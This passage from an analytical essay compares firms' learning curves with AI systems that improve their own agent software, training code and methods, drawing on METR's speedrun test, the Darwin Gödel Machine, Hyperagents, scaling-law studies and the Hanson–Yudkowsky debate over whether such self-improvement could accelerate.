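METR then gave the task to AI agents, which are models that plan and run experiments on their own. Six models started from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and each could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and on experiments. METR measured each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the model and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on any budget smaller than this, and less on any larger one.

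GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived retesting. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5 per cent, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. GPT-5.5 managed about 1 per cent after trying some 650 variants, most of them small changes to settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described much of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people could get a 1 per cent speedup for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The agents made quick progress early on and later gains took far more money, a pattern that is more robust than the dollar figures.

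Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this shape by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches, while a human is slower but can reach them all. The share of apples still on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

λ is the share within the robot's reach. Spending on humans and agents is x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. If λ is 0.2, no amount of spending on agents alone can remove more than a fifth of the apples. A second copy of the same agent would search the branches that the first has already cleared, so two agents are worth less than twice as much as one. Human effort, by contrast, removes a constant percentage of the remaining apples per dollar. This agrees with the stable human costs in the speedrun, but it is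 an assumption of the model and does not explain them.

On this account, the agents slow down because they run out of improvements they are able to find. The workers in Muth's model, by contrast, could in principle find any method but took longer and longer to find a better one. A better agent can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, so Cunningham and Shetty expect each generation of models to bring a one-time jump followed by a plateau. They think these jumps could merge into smooth progress if developers release models often enough.

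Results from newer models give some support to the idea of a rising reach. The Decoder notes that METR's test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a larger comparison on another track of the contest, where entrants try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible, mainly by changing the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best result for Opus 4.8 is 3,018 steps. Fable 5 passed that within 24 hours, reaching 3,010, and eventually got down to 2,726. These are the company's own figures for each model's best run, and a newer model may have seen earlier solutions in its training data. METR found signs of such exposure when it started agents from a much older record.

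In Cunningham and Shetty's model, such jumps become self-sustaining only if each generation of AI improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. Whether that happens depends on how many useful changes are just beyond the current system's ability. If many are, a small gain in ability could lead to a larger one. If most of the remaining gains need deep new ideas, progress stalls until people find some.

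### Whether a changing task removes the slowdown

AI developers build larger models, train them for new kinds of work and invent new ways to test them, so they resemble a carmaker over several decades more than a plant that makes one car model. Much of their daily work is still optimisation against a fixed score, and the two kinds of work help each other. For example, the community around Keller Jordan's speedrun, a contest with a fixed target, produced Muon, an optimiser that developers later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

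*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as a search through a given set of possibilities, which basic research then shifts. When both continue at a constant level, technology improves at the pace of basic knowledge. More applied research brings the technology in use closer to the limit set by basic knowledge, but it doesn't raise the long-run rate of improvement. If AI agents only tune known training methods, making the agents cheaper would have the same limited effect.

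*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) describes a worker who keeps improving a task until they fail to spot another opportunity. If the chance of spotting one is 90 per cent each time, the worker makes nine improvements on average before stopping. A tool that makes improvements easier raises the value of each one but leaves the average at nine. Raising the chance of spotting an opportunity to 95 per cent increases the average to 19. An AI that is good at finding new problems could therefore prolong progress far more than one that only solves given problems faster.

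Even that would not guarantee that progress accelerates, because new problems may be harder than old ones. Suppose that exploring a new line of research doubles the productivity of later research, and that the first line takes a year. If every line requires the same amount of work, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so progress accelerates. If each line requires twice as much work as the one before, each takes a year and progress is steady. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows. This is the φb condition again, with whole lines of research in place of aeroplanes. The fixed product accounts for most of the slowdown within a single learning curve, and a new task restarts that curve, but progress across tasks accelerates only if the work needed for each new task grows more slowly than the ability to do it.

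## How far firms change the way they learn

A new product restarts a learning curve, but a firm could also make the curve steeper by getting better at learning. To do so, it would have to change the learner, meaning whatever turns experience into improvement. In a firm, the learner is its people and routines, and a better one means a larger b in the factory equation. Firms do attempt this, and researchers have measured some of the results. If firms never tried, their slowing curves would be weak evidence about an AI system that can alter its own training method.

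### Deliberate learning at work

Adler and Clark (1991), in *Behind the Learning Curve*, distinguish first-order learning, which is improvement through repetition (as when a riveter gets faster with practice), from second-order learning, which is deliberate change to how an organisation learns. They modelled productivity in two manufacturing departments of an electronic equipment company, using cumulative output as a proxy for repetition, and engineering changes and workforce training as proxies for deliberate change.

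Lapré reports that engineering work raised productivity and training disrupted it in one department, while the reverse happened in the other. Drawing on case material from the company, Adler and Clark attribute the difference to the reason for the engineering work. Changes that make a product easier to build tend to help production, but changes that make it perform better can disrupt production, presumably because they alter the workers' task.

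Engineering changes and training are only rough measures of second-order learning. If engineers replace a fiddly connector with a simple one, the department builds faster but has not become better at learning. Training is a closer measure, because it changes the people who do the learning. The study covers only two departments, so it can show that deliberate change may help or hurt, but not how often it does either.

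In semiconductor factories, deliberate work can matter more than repetition. Lapré cites a study by Hatch and Mowery (1998) of yield, the share of chips that work. While a manufacturing process was new, its yield depended on cumulative engineering work and not on cumulative production volume. Once the process had matured, both contributed. But introducing a new process disrupted learning on existing ones, and that disruption does not appear in the new process's learning curve.

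How an organisation learns also seems to affect how steep its learning curve is. Pisano and colleagues (2001) followed sixteen hospitals that adopted the same minimally invasive heart surgery and found that they learned at very different rates. The researchers examined two of the hospitals closely and found that the teams differed in how stable they were, whether they discussed operations afterwards and how the surgeons coached them. A hospital could change all of these, but we cannot tell from two hospitals that differ in so many ways which difference mattered.

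Staff often have little reason to attempt such changes. Tucker and colleagues (2002) observed nurses dealing with 120 problems, and in 92 per cent of cases the nurses fixed the immediate problem and ignored its possible causes. Lapré lists several reasons: patching a problem made nurses feel competent, their workload was heavy, and their lower status may have discouraged them from taking up a physician's time. Working on the cause of a problem also takes time away from patients, and the benefit comes later. An organisation can therefore have plenty of scope for second-order learning but use very little of it.

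### Quality projects in a tyre-cord factory

The most detailed evidence comes from a factory that made tyre cord, the steel wire that reinforces tyres. Lapré, Mukherjee and Van Wassenhove (2000), in a paper also called *Behind the Learning Curve*, studied a decade of the factory's quality programme. They had analysed 62 of its improvement projects in an earlier paper, and now examined how the accumulating projects affected its waste rate, the percentage of products it had to scrap.

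They classified projects by two kinds of knowledge. A project produced know-why if its staff learned what caused a problem, for instance through statistical experiments. It produced know-how if the staff tried a remedy and confirmed that it worked.

| Type of project | Know-why | Know-how | Effect on waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | Low | Low | No significant effect |
| Artisan skills | Low | High | No significant effect |
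| Non-validated theories | High | Low | Slowed its reduction |
| Operationally validated theories | High | High | Sped up its reduction |

Only a quarter of the projects made waste fall faster. The harmful ones often came from experts in the company's central research department, whose ideas were not yet ready for full-scale production. A factory that ran twice as many projects with the same mix would also have had twice as many harmful ones.

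*Creating and Transferring Knowledge for Productivity Improvement in Factories*, by Lapré and Van Wassenhove, describes a company that set up a "model line" to learn about production through scientific experiments. The line reliably produced the useful combination of know-why and know-how, and the paper reports huge productivity gains. This is probably the clearest example in this literature of a firm redesigning how it learns. The company then tried to reproduce the model line in its other plants, but the results were disappointing. According to Lapré, the copies lacked management support and the range of expertise needed to solve problems that crossed departments.

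Firms do sometimes redesign the learner. The tyre-cord company did it deliberately and profited, but most of its projects did not help, and it had trouble repeating its greatest success. The exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the study covers only one company and Lapré and colleagues call it exploratory.

### What a steeper curve would achieve

Suppose a plant is far more successful than that and permanently raises b from 0.32 to 0.5. Its progress ratio improves from 80 per cent to about 71 per cent, close to that of Boeing's bomber plant. By the earlier derivation for a fixed workforce, productivity now grows in proportion to time instead of time to the power 0.47. A tenfold increase in elapsed time therefore raises productivity tenfold instead of threefold.

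This is a large commercial advantage, but it is not an acceleration. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. A plant with a b of 0.5 from the beginning would raise its productivity by 10 per cent between the tenth and eleventh years, compared with 4.6 per cent for the ordinary plant. Ten years later, the figures would be 5 and 2.3 per cent.

When a plant makes the change midway, its productivity immediately starts to grow a little more than one and a half times as fast as before, because its percentage growth rate is proportional to b. That rate then falls again, though more gently than on the old curve.

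A series of such redesigns could raise b past the threshold for acceleration. If each multiplied b by the same factor, the second would raise it from 0.5 to 0.78 and the third to 1.22, which is above the threshold. This would require a firm that has become better at learning to use that ability to improve its learning again, by a similar proportion each time. The tyre-cord company's experience makes this seem less likely, because it struggled to transfer a single redesign to plants it already owned.

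### Improving the improvers

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart devised a scheme for organisations that treats changing the way they learn as a separate kind of work. A activity is an organisation's ordinary work, which the Doug Engelbart Institute calls "business as usual". B activity improves A activity, and C activity improves B activity. In an example from *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*, people who make shoes do A activity, people who improve the shoes or the way of making them do B activity, and people who make those improvers better at their job do C activity.

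In the tyre-cord company, drawing wire was A activity and a project to cut waste was B activity. Setting up the model line was C activity, because it led to better projects. The engineering changes Adler and Clark studied were mostly B activity, so they are a poor test of whether a firm can change how it learns. Engelbart thought organisations should make C activity a central part of their strategy. Many companies spend heavily on B activity but seldom think about how to do it better.

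In this scheme, a firm could add a fourth level to improve the third, and a fifth to improve the fourth. Scholars of business strategy found the same regress in dynamic capabilities, the abilities a firm uses to change its ordinary ones. A carmaker's ability to build cars is ordinary, while its ability to develop new models is dynamic. David Collis, in *How Valuable Are Organizational Capabilities?* (1994), pointed out that no such ability is a final source of advantage, because a rival can always overtake it with one from a higher level. A firm that is good at developing products may lose to one that is good at improving its product development, which may lose in turn to one that is good at finding such improvements.

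Sidney Winter, in *Understanding Dynamic Capabilities* (2003), gave an economic reason why firms don't keep adding levels. A dynamic capability usually requires specialised staff and other long-term commitments, which cost money even when there is little worth changing. A firm that instead improvises when problems arise mostly avoids these costs the rest of the time. If opportunities for useful change are rare or small, it can undercut a firm that maintains a dynamic capability.

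Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on production, and its engineers find savings worth $2 million. A programme that makes the engineers 10 per cent more effective is worth another $200,000. A team that makes such programmes 10 per cent more effective adds $20,000, which is less than one person's salary. A manager can therefore sensibly stop at the second or third level, even if higher levels would bring some improvement.

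The amounts shrink because each level improves the one below it by only a tenth. If each level doubled the effectiveness of the one below, every new level would add another $2 million and the firm would have good reason to continue. The regress is therefore an obstacle only if the gains at each level are small compared with their cost. The gains also depend on the size of the business. Finding a better method costs about the same in a small plant as in a large one, but the large plant can apply it to more output, so a small firm that puts all its resources into improving its own methods is usually making a bad investment.

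### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson opened his debate with Yudkowsky by imagining a company, UberTool, that makes exactly that investment. He started from the observation that people use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a cycle. If the cycle is short and each tool helps a lot with the next, the whole set can improve quickly for a while, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually ran out soon, and counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

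UberTool claims to have found a set of tools that could start another storm. It plans to sell at most a few minor patents, keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It intends to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

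Hanson then offered Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. His team built a working hypertext system. In 1968, in San Francisco, he showed about a thousand computer professionals interactive text, video conferencing, email and the first computer mouse the public had seen. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. Hanson chose him because Engelbart had understood unusually early that computer tools could improve one another, and had foreseen what many of them would look like.

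Engelbart's team did not pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson's *Friendly Teams* recounts that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because an effective tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have made much difference to Engelbart.

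This is an imperfect test because the team lost its funding and might have gone further with more money. But by then it had worked on the plan for years. If the tools had greatly increased the team's ability to build better tools, it should have needed less and less outside help to keep improving.

Yudkowsky agreed that an attempt to run Engelbart's project as an UberTool would have failed. He thought the tools helped with too little of the work. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was struggling with the typewriter, a computer he expected to make people 20 per cent more productive would make them only 2 per cent more so. Most of the effort goes into finding good ideas and arguments, and Engelbart could not redesign the parts of the brain that find them.

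Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small team gets most of its technology from the rest of the world. If the team creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making it 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 per cent. That makes φ about 0.01 in the factory equation, so even a b of 2, far above the usual range for firms, would produce a loop gain of only 0.02.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of this carries over to AI. Yudkowsky emphasised how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own further work, and how much earlier successes help with later ones. He thought these factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why advantages would accumulate more for AI systems than for human teams with tools. Engelbart's failure supports Hanson's view only if AI systems depend on outsiders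 about as much as Engelbart's laboratory did. An AI that could do most of the work of chip designers and programmers would depend on them much less.

Some readers of Hanson's posts objected that the UberTool plan had succeeded across the whole computer industry rather than inside one laboratory. Engineers use today's chips to design the next generation, and hundreds of millions of people use descendants of Engelbart's inventions. This is a good objection to treating the laboratory's fate as evidence that computer tools barely improve one another, because much of the feedback happened outside the laboratory.

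The spread of Engelbart's inventions shows that a single firm can be too small a unit for measuring the feedback loop. It is much weaker evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the computer industry also had growing numbers of engineers and growing amounts of money. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that steady progress in semiconductors required ever more research effort. This suggests that the industry's feedback was too weak to sustain that progress without those growing inputs.

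In a later post, *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson counts at least four events, beginning with natural selection, that greatly increased the rate at which other innovations accumulated. The rate was fairly steady between those events, so he concludes that changes in how people innovate had a negligible net effect at most times. On this account, redesigning the learner usually achieves little but very occasionally has a very large effect. A sample of ordinary firms would be unlikely to include one of these exceptions, so it would make redesign seem less important than the longer record does.

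### What the measured curves already include

A sceptic can argue that the measured learning curves already include second-order learning. Many of the firms studied had engineers, training programmes and managers who wanted faster improvement. When researchers plot a plant's unit cost against its cumulative output alone, the estimated b includes any gains from this deliberate work. Taking a measured b of 0.32 and adding an allowance for the firm's ability to change how it learns would therefore be double counting. Even with any such gains included, no progress ratio in Dutton and Thomas's survey was as low as 50 per cent, the threshold for a fixed workforce.

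A critic of the comparison with AI can accept all of this and still object that firms changed only part of the learner. They changed procedures, teams and training, but not human brains. They also made little use of the freedom they had, as with the nurses who rarely looked for causes. A measured learning curve reflects only the changes firms made to how they learn, so it cannot show what would happen if every part of the learner could be changed.

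The sceptic has the better argument about how fast another firm will improve, because that firm will face much the same constraints. That argument applies to AI only if AI developers are similarly limited in how far they can change the learner. Existing studies also give little idea of how strongly b responds to such changes. By 2011, Lapré could find only two studies that had measured over time the steps between experience or deliberate effort and better performance. One was the study of the tyre-cord factory, and the other counted the staff suggestions that a car-parts maker had implemented. Both found that deliberate learning can improve a factory's results, but neither estimated how much steeper a curve becomes when a firm doubles the effort it puts into learning how to learn.

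## What AI changes when it redesigns the learner

AI researchers are better placed than firms to measure how much redesigning the learner steepens the learning curve, because they can train one design at many sizes, plot its performance against compute, and repeat this with a changed design. They can also change parts of the learner that firms cannot, including the rule by which experience changes a model's weights. AI systems have begun to make some of these changes themselves, but the best-documented cases do not change how the model itself learns.

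### Three parts of the learner

A coding assistant consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it. The software gives the model instructions and tools, and determines what happens when an attempt fails. The model's weights come from a training run, which follows a recipe that specifies the data and how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. The architecture and the learning algorithm are more basic than the recipe. The architecture is the plan of the calculations inside the model, and the learning algorithm turns the model's errors into changes to its weights.

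| Part | What a redesign changes | What stays fixed | How the change reaches the next system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Prompts, tools and the code that runs the model | The weights and everything that produced them | Someone copies the code |
| Training recipe and data | What the model trains on, in what order and for how long | The architecture and the basic learning rule | A developer trains a new model |
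| Architecture or learning algorithm | How the model calculates, or how errors change its weights | Often the data and the chips | A developer trains a new model, usually after trials at several sizes |

The distinction between redesigning the learner and changing one part of an existing recipe isn't always clear. For example, Muon, the optimiser that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, is a learning rule, but a developer can add it to an existing recipe without changing the rest.

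Agent software is the part of the learner most like what firms already redesign. Better code can organise a model's work without changing the model's abilities, much as a surgical team can improve by discussing its operations afterwards. A new architecture is closer to giving the surgeons different brains. It also takes longer to test, because a developer has to train a model from scratch to evaluate it.

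### Lower curves and steeper curves

Researchers often judge the training of a language model by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. As they spend more compute C on training, the loss L tends to follow a power law:

L = F + a × C^(−α)

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below F, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss falls as a power of compute, just as unit cost falls as a power of output in Wright's formula. The number a sets the level of the curve and α sets its slope. The slope α differs from the learning exponent b because it relates a model's loss to the compute in one training run, whereas b relates productivity to everything a plant has built so far.

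A redesign can lower a, which saves the same share of compute at every scale, or it can raise α, which makes the saving grow with scale. The table compares two new methods that both need a third of the old method's compute in a small training run. One keeps α at 0.067 and the other raises it to 0.093. The entries show how many times as much compute the old method would need to match each new method.

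| New method | Small run | 1,000 times more compute | 1,000,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower curve, same slope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Steeper curve | 3 | 44 | 640 |

A developer who tested both redesigns only in small runs could not tell them apart. The one with the steeper learning curve leads to far larger gains in the long run, but only if the developer's compute keeps growing, and that growth is an outside input. With fixed compute, either redesign improves the next model once.

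Even then, a steeper curve has one lasting effect, which is that later efficiency gains, which act much like extra compute, reduce the loss by more. A 1 per cent gain lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 0.093 per cent on the steeper curve, compared with 0.067 per cent on the old one. If AI's research ability responds to falling loss in the same way on both curves, the steeper one makes the feedback loop about 39 per cent stronger. In the factory equation, this would be a rise in φ. It would raise a loop gain of 0.8 to 1.1, which is past the threshold, but a loop gain of 0.5 only to 0.7.

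### Evidence that a redesign can change the slope

Early evidence suggested that better designs only lowered the curve. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how errors fell as training data grew, and found power laws in every domain they tested. Better architectures and optimisers reduced the error for a given amount of data but did not change the exponent. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, came to a similar view from historical data. They tried letting the exponents in their statistical model change over time, found that the effect was negligible and left it out of their main results.

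In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the question directly by training old and new designs at a range of sizes. The old design was the LSTM, which reads a text in order and updates a running memory. The new one was the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which relates the words of a passage to one another directly. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067 and the modern Transformer's was 0.093, the two slopes in the table above. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

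They found hardly any steepening since then. A Transformer without four later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, and changing the optimiser also made little difference to the slope. The refinements lowered the curve, but their benefits overlapped. In small models, all the tested changes since the LSTM together gave a 7.9-fold saving, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. Multiplying the gains from separate discoveries is therefore likely to overestimate future progress.

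A change of recipe has also produced savings that depend on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the benefit of this correction first shrinks and then grows as training runs get larger, so it is not a simple change of slope.

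Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency has increased by a factor of 3,360 since 2012, extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2023. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling contributed a factor of 3.7. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

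The exact figures are unreliable. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers training runs with many thousands of times more compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves made to match the losses measured in small runs. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. But the two changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so their importance is more certain than the size of the total.

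The disagreement with the earlier historical analysis may come from the difficulty of separating the effects of scale from those of time, a problem that also affects learning curves in firms. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so compute and calendar time rose together, and a statistical fit can easily attribute gains from scale to the passage of time. Controlled experiments avoid this problem, but only at sizes researchers can afford to train.

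Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers of one fixed design. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so by that measure it makes no progress. The apparent progress comes entirely from growing compute and would end if compute stopped growing. A record of fast algorithmic progress is therefore weak evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration unless researchers separate out the part that depended on larger training runs.

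Researchers have made the learner's curve steeper at least once, with the Transformer, so the slope is not a fixed property of machine learning. But people designed the Transformer, and one such change is not a recursive loop. The best-documented cases of AI redesigning itself involve changes to agent software.

### Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the rewrite would help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody could build a workable version until capable language-model agents arrived. Even now, many systems improve only within limits that people set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human researchers write the search procedures for the prompt-improving systems it covers, and that these procedures stay the same while the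 agent learns.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a log of one of the parent's attempts at a task and proposes a new feature.
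3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The first agent solved 20 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents' changes to themselves included finer editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best one. Some of the improvement therefore came from using more computation on each problem.

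Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the modifications, and the model weights never changed. The agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents or the step in which o1 proposed features.

To see how much self-improvement contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every modification, and it reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench. A fixed improver achieved 19 of the 30 percentage points, and letting the improver change itself added 11. The comparison somewhat favours the full system, which cost more than twice as much to run. Still, the improver seems to have got better at modifying agents, since 51.3 per cent of the agents in the full run could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent with the fixed improver.

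The fixed improver's gains tapered off quickly. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the full system would keep improving in a longer run, and they expect the underlying model to limit its gains. A score capped at 100 per cent also makes acceleration hard to detect, because even a process that was speeding up would appear to slow down near the cap.

Whether the new software helps the next model depends on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems with the original agent code and 59.5 per cent with the evolved code. But the researchers had tested the best Polyglot agent with o3-mini, and when they switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code raised that model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

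### Making the improver editable

Later systems have tried to improve the search itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. This measure is closer than the agent's own score to the ability that matters for a feedback loop.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further and combined the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications into one program that the agent can edit in full. This removes the fixed step in which o1 proposed features. It also addresses the regress that firms face when they try to improve their improvers, because the improver modifies itself instead of relying on another level above it.

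In coding, the extra freedom brought no visible advantage. The Polyglot score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent after the same 80 rounds, about as much as with the original system. Zhang and colleagues had expected the freedom to help more on tasks where skill at the task does not make an agent good at rewriting code. Over 100 rounds on two such tasks, accuracy at predicting which research papers conferences had accepted rose from 0 to 71 per cent, and the score for designing the rewards that train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The first gain is exaggerated, because the initial agent scored zero only for not giving its answers in the required format. A version of the original system that people had adapted to these tasks by hand reached 59 per cent and 0.35, which was not significantly different from the editable system's results. The editable improver roughly replaced the human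 work of adaptation, which is useful but is not evidence of accelerating progress.

A transfer experiment bears more directly on second-order learning. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze the improver (the part that makes modifications), and had it build agents for an unfamiliar task, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver made almost no progress in 50 rounds. The evolved improvers produced large gains, and a further test showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the improver rather than from the task-solving code that came with it. Over the earlier runs, the agents had added features such as a lasting memory and a way to track performance. Learning the answer format probably explains some of the gain here too, because the starting agent again scored zero for getting the format wrong. Even so,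 the agents carried a better way of improving into a new field, while the tyre-cord company struggled to do this between its own plants.

Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. The AI model, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. A frozen AI model may limit such a system as reach limits the robot in the apple-picking model. Better software can help the system find more of the improvements within its reach, but a developer probably has to train a better AI model to extend that reach.

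### Anthropic's training-code task

Results from successive models show how much a new model can add. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a test the company runs on every model it releases. The model is given code that trains a small AI model, and it repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code to make it as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

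Speedups multiply, so it is fairer to compare them in doublings. A 3-fold speedup is about 1.6 doublings and a 52-fold speedup about 5.7. On that scale, the newer model's speedup was roughly three and a half times the older one's, which is still a very large improvement for eleven months.

Gains also depend heavily on how optimised the code already is. A person can make Anthropic's code four times faster within a working day, so it must contain many easy improvements. In METR's speedrun test, Claude Opus 4.8 cut only about 1.5 per cent from a heavily optimised record. The two results involve different models and tasks, but they are compatible, because a model can be far better than people at removing obvious waste and still find little to improve in code that experts have already optimised.

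The rise from 3 to 52 shows that Claude improved on this test, but not that each model helped make the next one better. Each model started again from the given code, and the test does not show how much of a model's speedup, if any, went into training its successor. Anthropic's staff, compute and data could also have changed between the two models.

To measure the loop, researchers would have to estimate how much a rise in one model's capabilities raises the next model's, with staff and compute held constant. Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough version of this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capabilities. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised it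 by about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, or 60 per cent of that threshold. They stress that the estimate is uncertain, and they see signs that the effect is growing.

They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. An AI could become extremely good at optimising code against a fixed score while improving much less at other kinds of algorithmic research, and that weakness would slow the self-improvement loop. Anthropic's task has a fixed goal and a fixed score, so it measures the kind of ability that could improve faster than the others.

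### From better code to better learning

Speeding up training code saves time without changing how the model learns. Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to redesigning the learner. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open question of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one well enough to bring out the stronger model's full ability. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

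This shows that AI can invent a better training method for a problem with a clear score. But the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, which would have to benefit for the self-improvement loop to continue. Expensive large-scale tests are therefore still necessary, even when agents can generate ideas cheaply.

This obstacle is likely to be greater for architectures. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale can look modest in small experiments, so a shortage of compute can prevent researchers from discovering it. An AI that runs thousands of small trials would tend to select whatever lowers the curve at small scale. It would have to train each promising design at several sizes to recognise a steeper curve. Zhang and colleagues imagined that the Darwin Gödel Machine could one day rewrite its own training scripts and train a new model,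 but left this for later because of the compute required and the added complexity.

Anthropic gives a reason to think such redesigns matter less than they seem to. Ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at that work. If incremental work drives most progress, an AI could speed up the field greatly without inventing a new architecture.

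Anthropic may be right that automating incremental work would make AI progress much faster, even though small refinements account for only about 12 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the past gains that Gundlach and colleagues measure. They measure savings in training compute, and do not count the engineering that makes large training runs possible or the later training that teaches models to reason. The Transformer's advantage also became large only because people did the incremental work of scaling it up. Whether automating this work would make progress accelerate without more compute is a separate question.

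AI systems have redesigned their own agent software, and in at least one case they carried a better method of redesign into a new task. They have also improved training code and training methods on small problems with fixed scores. But human researchers produced the clearest steepening of a scaling curve. It has been argued, but not yet shown, that an AI could find such changes itself and that each would help it find the next. Sceptics therefore cannot treat the learner in AI as fixed, but nobody has yet shown that AI can redesign it often and deeply enough to escape the slowdown seen in firms.

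## Where know-how is held in firms and in AI systems

An AI system might pull ahead of firms by keeping and sharing more of what it learns, even if it learns no better than they do. Critics of the comparison often object that firms consist of human workers. This objection combines two claims. One is that human know-how, meaning practical knowledge of how to do a task, is slow to copy and easy to lose. The other is that a worker's underlying ability to learn stays the same, whatever the firm learns. A firm that kept a perfect record of its know-how would solve the first problem, but its workers would still be no better at learning.

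### What workers carry with them

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) examines detailed data from a major carmaker's assembly plant. Defects per car fell steeply in the first weeks of production and more gently afterwards. The plant later added a second shift, whose workers had missed those early weeks, but their defect rate began close to the level the first shift had reached by then. This suggests that the plant's know-how was not mostly in its workers' heads, because otherwise the second shift would have started with a defect rate near the first shift's initial one.

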